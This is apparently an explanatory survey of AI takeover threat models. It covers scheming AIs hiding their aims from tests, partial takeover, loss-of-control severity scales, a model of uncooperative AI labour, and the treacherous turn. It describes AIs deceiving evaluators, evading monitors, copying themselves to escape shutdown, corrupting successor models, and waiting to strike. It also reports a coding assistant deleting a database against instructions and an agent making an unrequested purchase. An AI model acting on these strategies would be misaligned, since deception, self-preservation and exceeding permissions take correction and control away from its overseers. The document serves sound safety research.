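
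One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming was less hopeful. As AIs get better at recognising tests and developers train against the misbehaviour they can see, the observed rate of misbehaviour may fall to zero without anyone having fixed the cause. Developers would then think they had made progress when their tests had stopped detecting the problem.

A further reply to Barak describes how alignment could fail even if the methods carried over perfectly. Suppose training gives a weak AI goals very close to what humans want, but slightly off. The AI does mostly helpful things because it lacks the power to do anything else. The same training then gives a much stronger AI the same slightly wrong goals, and it finds that it can satisfy them better by removing humans. Better tests of honesty would not prevent this, since the AI need not have hidden anything. The example assumes that a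 small error in an AI's goals becomes catastrophic once the AI is powerful enough. People who expect AIs to have more modest aims, or to respect some limits, will not accept this assumption.

### The gap between hiding and winning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described the problem of testing more exactly in another reply to Barak. Scheming AIs might become able to hide their aims reliably at a capability level far below the one at which AIs could together take over. If so, researchers could catch and study schemers only below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second.

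The schemers that researchers catch may also be misleading examples, because an AI that hides badly could differ in other important ways from one that hides well. Close to X, researchers would miss many schemers. If a new training method made the signs of scheming disappear, researchers could not tell whether it had removed the scheming or had made the AI slightly better at concealment, since at that level a slight improvement would be enough to hide the signs.

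The worry that tests are useless depends on AIs becoming able to hide their scheming at a capability level (X) well below the level they need to take over (Y). Greenblatt called that case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. If X were above Y, an AI capable of taking over would still reveal its scheming in tests, and people would have a chance to catch it before they deployed it. If X were only a little below Y, methods that worked on the last detectable schemers would need to work on AIs just slightly more capable.

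Suppose, for illustration, that AIs can hide their aims once they can complete month-long tasks (X) and can take over once they can complete year-long ones (Y). If the length of the tasks they can complete grows fourfold each year, the world would spend a little under two years between X and Y. Slower growth would give researchers more time, but their methods would still have to keep working across the same increase in capability.

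Better monitoring narrows the gap by raising level X. Improving security in the rest of the world raises level Y, which delays the danger but also widens the gap. The delay is probably worth having, but better security does not necessarily make defenders' tests more informative.

Researchers could also try to make schemers reveal themselves. Greenblatt suggests training some schemers with goals that other AIs do not share, since these would be more likely to take risks or accept a deal from humans. Another commenter imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when it believes the chance is 23 per cent. If its developer can convince it that the chance is five points higher than it is, it will act on day 18, when the real chance is 18 per cent. If the takeover failed, the developer would learn something valuable.

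The gap argument assumes that AIs above X prefer to wait, and perhaps that they would be content to let a later AI win instead. Barak finds this hard to believe of an AI that already runs a large company and could pursue its own goals there.

### The first critical try

A critical try, in which failure leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, is not necessarily dangerous. Carlsmith's example is a sip from a bottle of water, which could contain a deadly poison, but the chance of that is tiny. Every existential risk leaves no chance to learn from failure, including the risk that a small experiment near a supervolcano sets it off. People should worry about a critical try only if they have some reason to think failure is fairly likely.

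Carlsmith also points out that people can learn from failures short of extinction, for example by catching an AI attempting a takeover. And they sometimes get hard things right the first time, as when engineers landed people on the moon after practising in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to the real ones.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that people will learn from weaker AIs but doubts that they will learn enough. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. This happened even though NASA had experience from earlier probes, had tested equipment on Earth and understood the physics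 involved. Researchers understand far less about how an AI works internally than NASA understood about fuel lines.

Yudkowsky's other space example is the Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates from Earth. In 1982 an update intended to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and engineers never regained contact. The mistake disabled their means of correcting it. Similarly, developers could not rely on correcting an AI later if it had learned to block changes to its goals. But Viking 1 had already landed on Mars and worked there for six years, so it is also an example of engineers succeeding at something very difficult without being able to make repairs by hand.

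Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss spacecraft and reactors that failed and leave out those that worked. A list of failures can show that good engineering is sometimes not enough, but not how often. Neither the moon landing's success nor the Mars Observer's failure shows whether an AI too weak to win is similar enough to one that could win for lessons from the first to apply to the second.

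Greenblatt therefore thinks the disagreement is about how much carries over, which Yudkowsky does not try to measure in his essay. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the researcher Sam Marks suggests thinking of each new level of AI capability as bringing some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which work with weaker AIs can change substantially. This work includes studying how to align and control them, strengthening the world's defences and using the AIs for safety research.

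On this model, humanity can face many critical tries and has to survive them all. If ten successive generations of AI each brought a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 per cent. Halving the risk from each generation would raise it to about 78 per cent. Success with one generation gives people more time and experience but does not guarantee that the same method will work on the next.

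Marks expects the series to end, either in catastrophe or when humans hand over to AIs that can manage the remaining risks. This makes it less obvious which event should count as the first critical try. Greenblatt lists three candidates: the moment when all existing AIs could take over if they conspired, the project of handing safety work over to AIs, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. Greenblatt thinks most of the difficulty lies in the handover, because people would have to get AIs that do the safety work well and avoid a takeover before then.

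## Major strategic advantage and partial takeover

An AI that could kill everyone but needs people to keep running does not have a decisive strategic advantage. Kaj Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) argues that it may be unwise to study only AIs able to rule the world, because an AI without that ability could still cause a catastrophe.

Sotala therefore defined a lower standard, the major strategic advantage (MSA), as having advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala's 2018 summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill at least ten million people (about one in 800 of those now alive).

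The figure comes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a 2009 review by Seth Baum. Sotala's definition uses only the death toll. An AI that disabled the world's payment systems for a year might meet the older definition but not Sotala's, unless enough people died as a result.

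An MSA is an ability to do damage, and an agent can have one without controlling much. Sotala points out that whoever commands a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence. Such leaders have an MSA, but none of them rules the world. An AI could also achieve a partial takeover, in which its control is real but limited in reach, without having an MSA. For example, it might secretly run a medium-sized bank for years without being able to kill anywhere near ten million people.

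### Routes to power

Sotala lists several ways for AIs to become dangerous. Three involve a sudden jump in power, and Sotala's earlier post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) explains how they work. In a hardware overhang, plenty of powerful computers already exist when somebody discovers how to build general intelligence, so thousands or millions of AIs could be running soon after the first. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware, move onto it, and design the next generation faster. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a smarter successor. Any of these could set off another. Power could also shift gradually, as businesses replace workers with cheaper machines until AIs run large parts of society.

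Sotala also thinks an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. It would need only certain "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be at these depends on its opponents' defences.

A capable AI also needs freedom to act. It might escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness, or its owners might release it. The reasons Sotala gives for a deliberate release include commercial pressure, crime, moral conviction, misplaced trust and the desperation of someone close to death. Some AIs would not need to be free. If an AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, employees may not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

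Sotala combines these elements into four example scenarios, two of which involve only a major advantage.

| Scenario | Advantage | Source of power | How the AIs gain autonomy | Number of AIs | Capability at which they turn on humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One | High |
| The gradual takeover | Major | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several | High |
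| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several | Low |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | Crucial capabilities | Officially confined, but in control | One | High |

### Aiming for less than the world

An AI that could not yet take over the world might still turn on its creators because it has rivals. Suppose two AIs could each win if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so an AI may do better to act now, even with a poor chance of success, than to wait while its chances get worse. In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many fairly weak systems reason this way, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

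Other AIs might not want to take over the world. Sotala suggests that an AI might only want to act more independently and be able to defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith similarly writes that AIs may just want somewhat more freedom, more resources or a better chance of survival, as many power-seeking humans do. An AI's time horizon also matters. A takeover that needs a week wouldn't help an AI that cares only about delivering a coffee in the next five minutes.

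Katja Grace adds, in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, that smaller gains may be worth at least as much relative to the effort they take. Taking over 1 per cent of the world might give an AI something like 1 per cent of the future in expectation. If the first 1 per cent is much easier to get than the other 99, an ambitious AI could reasonably start there.

But an AI with modest aims may still attempt a larger takeover than those aims require. Carlsmith notes that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing, and one likely reason is that rebels who lose can expect severe punishment however little they asked for. Similarly, if a developer would shut down an AI for stealing even one server, the AI has less reason to stop there.

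### Five ways to fall short

People use "partial takeover" for attempts that fall short in different ways. One is having a low chance of success, which describes the attempt beforehand rather than its result. An AI with a 5 per cent chance of conquering the world is making a weak attempt at a total takeover, and if it succeeds, the takeover will be total. The probability of complete success also doesn't measure what the AI might gain if it fails to take the whole world. For example, two AIs could each have a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, while only one of them also had a 50 per cent chance of gaining control of a company.

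An AI's control may also have **limited reach**, covering only some territory or institutions. Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023) treated control as a matter of degree, comparing superhuman AI with precedents such as corporations and human intelligence. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, these precedents imply that AIs would control between 5 and 60 per cent of current human resources, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. The average probabilities of human extinction by 2070 were only 0.03 to 4 per cent. The resource estimates are weak evidence that partial control is likely, because an expected share of 20 per cent could mean either that AIs are sure to control a fifth of the world's resources or that they have a one in five chance of controlling all of them.

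An AI may hold control only briefly. It might run a country's government for a week before the army removed it, or give up control without a fight. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to dominate humans but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. Once it became much stronger, it might leave people alone, particularly if its goals were modest.

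An AI can also do great damage without gaining control. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes ordinary accidents from losing control of an AI that seeks power. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown "remains passive", whereas a power-seeking AI may resist people's attempts to deal with it. An attempted takeover can cause both kinds of damage, and the passive kind remains after people defeat the AI.

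Finally, an AI may have to accept **shared control**, with humans or with other AIs. This is more plausible when no system is far ahead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race in which two American companies are each only a month behind the leader. If misaligned AIs at such companies could not defeat one another, they might have to divide power.

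Most of these properties are logically independent. An AI could rule the whole world for a day or one company for a century, and it could do either alone or with partners. Its chance of success does not determine how much it was trying to gain, and the amount of control it gains does not determine how many people die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25 per cent. If these rough personal guesses are anywhere near right, a total takeover would probably leave survivors, though even a failed attempt could kill millions.

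Some combinations of these properties are impossible. Control cannot outlast the AI that holds it unless a successor takes over, and an AI with no control has none to share. Some properties also tend to occur together. An AI that controls only a small area has more opponents outside it, so it will probably lose power sooner. Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to be more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because it would be harder for them to secure a very high chance of victory otherwise.

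### Hard cases

**An AI destroys civilisation and itself.** This AI has an MSA but does not take over in any lasting sense, because nobody is in control afterwards. If everyone dies, humans lose all influence over the future, as in the most extreme takeover. If some survive, they could begin to rebuild without an AI opposing them. Threatening to shut an AI down would do little to deter it if its plan already includes its own destruction.

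**An AI secretly controls a leading AI company.** It has few buildings and employees under its control, but it may already control what matters most, the goals of every future model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which companies hand AI research over to misaligned agents, and those agents influence training so that their more capable successors are misaligned too. Human managers could still make ordinary business decisions, such as setting prices, while this happened.

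A single company might also be able to threaten a state. *Could a company overpower nations* considers a firm that keeps its most advanced AI to itself. If progress were fast enough, exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce might let the firm develop weapons that could threaten the American military. The paper also suggests that a company could instead sell the government AIs that were secretly loyal to the company. Both examples concern ambitious humans, but an AI in control of the company could use the same methods. The AI would have an MSA only once the company's technology was dangerous enough, which might be long after it took control of the company.

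**An AI rules a single state.** For the world, this is a partial takeover. For the state's citizens, it may be as complete as any other takeover, since they could lose their political power, their livelihoods and any safe way to leave. Whether the AI also has a major strategic advantage depends largely on the state's weapons. If the state has a human president, whether the AI has taken over depends on who wins when the two disagree. A president who can overrule or replace the AI is using it to govern, which Bales's definition of takeover excludes. If the president can do neither, the AI rules through a figurehead.

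*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that can copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown might outlive the task they were given. No single authority could shut down all the copies, which would be scattered across different servers. If nobody ever removed them, humans would have permanently lost control of the AI, but this would hardly be a takeover, because the AI might control nothing except some rented machines.

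*What if Agent-4 breaks out* outlines a fictional timeline in which AIs start copying themselves outside human control in mid-2026, and a much more capable AI escapes in October 2027. The early escapees could become more dangerous if they learned to improve themselves or stole newer models. If they did neither, they would fall further behind the AIs available to defenders.

People might therefore tolerate such an AI for a while. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that an AI may survive containment, provided it can no longer operate freely. But Gruetzemacher wants people to eliminate the threat before they relax the restrictions, because a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on many devices and restart from them.

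Suppose an AI's takeover attempt kills three million people before engineers shut it down. The death toll alone does not show that the AI had a major strategic advantage, because the threshold is ten million deaths. It may still have had one, since the definition concerns what the AI could have done.

The response to a takeover attempt might cause some of the deaths. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power and production systems, even if this causes catastrophic harm, to prevent something worse. Leaving out these deaths would understate the damage from a failed takeover. A failed attempt could also help a later one succeed. Sotala warns of "global turbulence", in which a catastrophe weakens institutions and makes long-term planning harder, so that the next AI to escape control does even more damage.

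### Whether partial control can last

Some critics would say that partial takeover hardly needs its own category because it would soon become total or collapse. In their view, once people discovered that an AI was running a company or a country, they would try to remove it, so it would have to keep expanding to be safe. If its abilities were also growing quickly, it might overtake all its opponents within months. Greenblatt gives an example of the pressure to expand, in which an AI without total dominance exterminates most people because they still slightly threaten it.

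Limited control can last among humans. States have lived beside stronger neighbours for centuries, partly because conquest takes a lot of resources. Bales points out that war can harm even the winner, and that a country can often get more from another by trading with it. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, though, because states rarely become several times more capable in a year. AIs might, so a balance between them could disappear much faster.

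Grace has a different reply, which does not require partial control to be stable. Even if conflict between different sets of values continued until one of them won everything, an AI with 1 per cent of the world would have some chance of winning, and Grace sees no obvious reason to put that chance above or below 1 per cent. The AI would then have a gamble with a similar expected value to a secure 1 per cent share. This is a good reason to think that an AI might still want partial control. It is less reassuring for humans, who might prefer losing 1 per cent of the future for certain to a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it.

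Even if critics are right that partial control never lasts, what people do during it can affect whether an AI takes over the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI holds a region, and that each year it has a 20 per cent chance of expanding to total control and a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Its partial control would last two years on average, and it would have a 40 per cent chance of eventually taking over the world. If people doubled their yearly chance of removing it to 60 per cent, its chance of taking over would fall to 25 per cent.

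### Whether the category is too wide

The other complaint is that graded scenarios differ too much to guide anyone. A few uncontrolled copies of a chatbot and an engineered plague might both count as less than total takeover, yet they call for very different responses. Even the narrower category of major strategic advantage ranges from an AI that could kill ten million people to one that could kill nearly everyone.

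This is a fair criticism of "partial takeover" as a label on its own. A planner also needs to know what the AI controls, how long it could keep control and how many people it could kill. Sotala would probably agree, since the chapter concludes that each scenario needs its own plausibility assessment and suitable safeguards. But people who focus on one detailed story may miss every other route to the same harm. Better defences against engineered diseases, for example, would help whether the AI had escaped or somebody had released it.

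Planners can also subdivide the category. Gruetzemacher first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, then matches the response to the severity of the incident. For a hostile AI, the mildest class calls for closer monitoring and targeted isolation, while the next might require shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. Preparation can make regaining control extremely costly where it would otherwise be impossible. For example, an AI that would otherwise have a decisive strategic advantage might not have one if humans kept physical switches that could quickly cut its energy supply.

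Officials can also rehearse particular cases. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. Such an exercise needs a specific attacker and a specific kind of damage, but its designers don't have to assume that the AI has already won.

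## Scales that grade loss of control

Planners who find "partial takeover" too vague can instead grade how far humans have lost control. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published such a scale in November 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worried that without a clear definition, officials might raise the alarm over minor failures and miss the early signs of serious ones.

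The scale has two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI and whatever it has already set going. If an AI releases a virus, for instance, switching off the AI does not end the epidemic. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards. Stix and colleagues compare persistence to how hard it is to stop a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up.

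One scale divides events into three degrees. A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One example is a coding assistant that wiped a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. Another is OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

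### Twelve scenarios and their prices

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Cost stands in for both axes, on the reasoning that a disaster costs more if it harms more people and if it takes longer to stop. A formula then turns the cost into a score:

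score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimate for human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself and robs financial systems | $3 billion | The "billions" stolen in the story | 64 | Bounded |
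| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Treating anxiety in an extra 1 per cent of US adults | 66 | Bounded |
| AIs that run power grids impose blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 5 to 15 per cent of US and EU electricity demand unmet for three months | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AIs escalate a clash between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Forecasts of the economic cost of a conflict over Taiwan | 86 | Bounded |
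| A security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Covid-19 | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down a web of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | The first three years of the Great Depression | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | The deaths of 25 to 35 per cent of humanity, at $50,000 each | 96 | Bounded |
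| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | The average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate for extinction | 100 | Strict |

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set how large a loss makes an incident a national-level event. An earthquake or flood qualifies at $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues used the cyberattack threshold, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They found no accepted figure for an existential catastrophe, so the line below strict loss of control is only illustrative.

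All 12 scenarios fall above the lower line, so Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not mean deviations when they write about loss of control. This inference is weak because people write scenarios to illustrate disasters, and few would write one about something as minor as an unwanted grocery order. The 12 scenarios also come from only eight works. Extinction may be over-represented too, since Stix and colleagues concede that it is unusually easy to quantify.

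Critch's "Production Web" appears at both of the higher degrees. In the story, people have to work out how to stop a network of automated companies. The loss of control is bounded if they organise a shutdown, which is followed by decades of economic disruption, and strict if they act too late and everyone dies. The degree can therefore depend on how well people respond as well as on how strong the AIs are.

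The scenario in which AI software engineers secretly run on their company's servers could fall on either side of the lower line. If the company were a retailer and spent $5 million investigating and rebuilding its systems, the event would score 45 and count as a deviation. If the agents locked the company out of its data and the losses reached $2 billion, the event would score 63, just inside the bounded range.

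At an AI developer, the same agents might be tampering with the next model before they had caused any harm. Stix and colleagues call such cases "suspended" loss of control, in which an AI may be gathering resources but the harm has not yet appeared. Their graph does not include this category. Because the scale measures the harm in a scenario's outcome, it would give this incident its lowest score while people could still easily stop it.

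### What the scores leave out

The graph plots severity against persistence, but Stix and colleagues use the same cost figure for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios and leave cases where severity and persistence differ to future research.

In a partial takeover, the harm done can be out of proportion to how long the AI's control lasts. A few copies of an AI might persist on rented servers because nobody can remove them, yet do almost no harm. A nationwide blackout might do enormous harm but end as soon as engineers restarted the grid. A planner would want to treat these cases differently, and a single cost figure cannot show why.

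The zero point is arbitrary as well. If the scale started at $1 million instead of $1, the national-risk line would move from 62 to 36. No scenario would change its degree, but deviations would take up much less of the graph. The logarithm also compresses the top of the scale. A plague that kills more than two billion people scores 96, only four points below extinction.

Bounded loss of control is therefore a very wide category. It includes both a $3 billion theft and that plague, so it ranges from far below to far above the ten million deaths in Sotala's definition of a major strategic advantage.

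The top degree has a different problem. Stix and colleagues base its boundary on existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That should include a world in which AIs rule permanently and people survive. Yet all four strict scenarios are priced as extinction, including one by the philosopher Leonard Dung about "permanent disempowerment". Dung defines this as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. He thinks extinction is its most likely form, but his definition also covers futures in which people survive.

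People who are permanently disempowered might still be richer than people are today. The economic cost would then be negative, and the formula could not produce a score, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The paper puts human disempowerment outside its scope and lists how to measure it as an open question. Its strict degree therefore works for extinction but not for what Bales calls disenfranchisement, which could be just as permanent.

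Grading the state of control instead of the damage would avoid some of this. Level 5 on a scale from the Institute for Security and Technology applies when control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. It still requires large-scale harm, but not extinction.

### Whether control can be regained

Official definitions differ on how long a loss of control must last. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full wording, given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), also lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but does not require the loss to be permanent.

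The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used a stricter definition, which required AI systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether a case would meet this definition if recovery was possible but extremely expensive. The 2026 edition seems to have resolved this, since ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a trade-press summary, describes regaining control as expensive or even impossible. Under that wording, humans can lose control and later regain it, provided that recovery is expensive enough.

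The two definitions differ on the hidden software engineers. Under the Code's definition, the company loses control as soon as the agents start running out of sight, because staff cannot direct or shut down something they do not know about. Under the Safety Report's, the company may not have lost control if an engineer could end the episode by cutting the power. But nobody will cut the power until somebody finds the agents, so this easy remedy may go unused for months. Once copies of the agents had spread to servers abroad, both definitions would probably apply.

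Stix and colleagues prefer to read the Code more narrowly. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the EU market, and a single wiped database has no such impact. This narrower reading keeps regulators from treating every software failure as an emergency, but it also makes the classification depend on consequences that may not be visible until later.

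People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* explains that the 2025 Safety Report distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight, whether or not anyone designed them to. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for effective oversight to be practical.

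Bales defines takeover as requiring AIs to seize power, so only active loss of control can amount to one. The 2026 Safety Report's conditions for loss of control also point mainly to active loss. They include the abilities to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

But the two can occur together. If managers have stopped reading the code that their AI engineers write, they have already passively lost some control, which would make it easier for an agent to hide. The distinction is independent of Apollo's three degrees, since passive loss could range from a company losing control of its pricing for a week to a civilisation losing control of its future permanently.

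### Levels of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, published in July 2026, starts from what people want to do rather than from what they can make an AI do. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person or group needs four things for this:

- the ability to choose goals and change them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
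- helpers and subsystems whose own goals are sufficiently compatible

AI can damage any of these, for example by accidentally disrupting the food supply, without gaining the control that people lose.

Lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. Someone who wants to buy bread at a particular shop usually wants to eat, and can go elsewhere if the shop closes. It is therefore possible to lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The company with hidden agents has lost control over who uses its servers, but it can still pay its staff and serve its customers. It might even replace every server and carry on.

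Conversely, people under AI rule might choose their own food, work and friends but have no say in how civilisation develops. This approach can therefore identify permanent disempowerment that an economic estimate would miss.

This broad concept of loss of control has a drawback for studying takeover. The paper accepts that people can lose some control through AI far weaker than superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. "Humans have lost control" is therefore true of so many situations that it is of little use for describing takeover without specifying which humans and which goals.

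### Accumulative risk

A disaster could also happen without any AI attempting to take power. In 2025 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished two kinds of existential risk from AI, decisive and accumulative. In Barrett and colleagues' summary, the decisive kind is an overt, quick takeover. In the accumulative kind, AI causes threats and vulnerabilities that build up gradually until something triggers a loss of control.

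For example, AI-assisted fraud might weaken a country's banks while fabricated news led people to ignore official warnings. Hospitals might also come to depend on a single company's model. A long power cut could then do far more damage than it would have ten years earlier, and the country might be unable to recover, even if none of the AIs involved had sought power.

Accumulative risk differs from a failed or partial takeover attempt, which has an agent behind it that people can identify, fight and perhaps bargain with. Defeating that agent ends the threat from it, although the damage remains. Accumulative risk has no such agent, and switching off any one of the systems would leave most of the weaknesses in place. Humanity could lose control of its future even if the probability of a serious attempt, *a*(*s*), stayed at zero at every level of AI strength.

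Barrett and colleagues discuss the distinction under the heading of speed, but speed does not fully capture it. An AI might spend ten years on a secret plan to seize power. That would be slow, but it would still be an attempt. They also mention gradual disempowerment alongside accumulative risk, but gradual disempowerment needs no trigger, because human influence could dwindle until none was left.

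An AI too weak to overthrow a healthy society might still overthrow one weakened by several years of damage to banks, hospitals and public trust. A failed attempt can also cause the turbulence that Sotala warns of, so someone who estimates the two risks separately may underestimate both.

### A model of uncooperative AI labour

Uncooperative behaviour might accumulate inside AI development as AIs do more of the work of building their successors. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, written mainly by David Johnston in 2026, describes this process mathematically. Its main quantity is the share of AI-development labour that is uncooperative. Labour counts as uncooperative if a thorough enough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it also tends to make successor systems behave the same way. The measure applies to tasks, so a model can be uncooperative in 5 per cent of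 its work.

Uncooperative labour spreads through leakage, in which humans and cooperative AIs accidentally produce uncooperative systems, and through self-propagation, in which uncooperative AIs produce more of their own kind. Developers prevent some of both by finding and fixing misbehaviour. How much they catch depends on how quickly humans and cooperative AIs improve monitoring compared with how quickly misbehaviour becomes harder to detect. Uncooperative AIs deliberately work on evading detection, but the growing complexity of AI systems also makes misbehaviour harder to see.

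If humans and cooperative AIs leak at the same rate, as the central estimate assumes, the core of the model is:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − *f*) × [*k*(1 − *u* + *h*) + *pu*]

Here *u* is the uncooperative share of AI labour, *h* is human labour relative to AI labour, *f* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed, *k* is the leakage rate, and *p* is how well uncooperative AIs reproduce compared with cooperative ones. The central estimates for today are *u* = 0.05, *h* = 5, *f* = 0.28, *k* = 0.062 and *p* = 1.

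With these values, new uncooperative labour is 0.72 × (0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05), or about 0.30. Total new labour is about 5.9, so roughly 5 per cent of it is uncooperative and the share holds steady. If AI labour grows until the human contribution is negligible and nothing else changes, about 8 per cent of new labour is uncooperative. The share then rises because uncooperative AIs are a larger part of the workforce that builds the next generation. As it rises, they also put more work into evasion.

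On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent, which EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AIs begin to contribute as much as humans. It eventually settles at about 25 per cent. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster progress would bring the same changes sooner.

Other plausible assumptions give very different results. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, 35 per cent of runs stayed below the 10 per cent line. Either halving the leakage rate or tripling the investment in monitoring would bring the central path below that line. But Johnston reports in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI* that raising self-propagation by only 3 or 4 per cent tips the model into full takeover.

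Self-propagation is also one of the values that researchers know least about. The central estimate of 1 is a starting assumption supported only by weak theoretical arguments. The model treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, although EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* acknowledges that uncooperative models and traits cannot yet survive without human help. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would settle near 1.5 per cent. Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions, which seems right because a small change in this poorly known value can decide the result.

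The 25 per cent figure does not estimate how much of the world AIs would control, because some of the uncooperative labour might be cheating on tests, with no aim of gaining power. The model is also least reliable when the uncooperative share is large, because it leaves out open conflict between the two groups of AIs. It does illustrate that gradual change can have an all-or-nothing result. If uncooperative AIs reproduce slightly better in one world than in another, they could dominate the first completely but persist as a minority in the second, without any AI making a decisive move.

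The observed rate of misbehaviour gives some indication of which path the world is on. Of the sampled runs in which this rate was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, 60 per cent ended well, compared with 29 per cent of the other runs. But for every good path there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a low rate could not prove that development was safe. In the model, developers never change their policy in response to what they see, but real developers could slow down or spend more on monitoring.

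## Whether an AI would act before it was sure of winning

A misaligned AI that is still too weak to take over can try anyway or wait. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it might wait, and called the result a **treacherous turn**. The AI cooperates with people while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning, even though its goals have not changed.

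The argument for waiting is that a weak AI gains little by rebelling and a lot by behaving well. A developer that catches it misbehaving will probably retrain or delete it. If it seems trustworthy, people will give it more computing power and access, which will improve its chance of taking over later. If every misaligned AI reasoned this way, people would see hardly any serious attempts before the one that succeeded.

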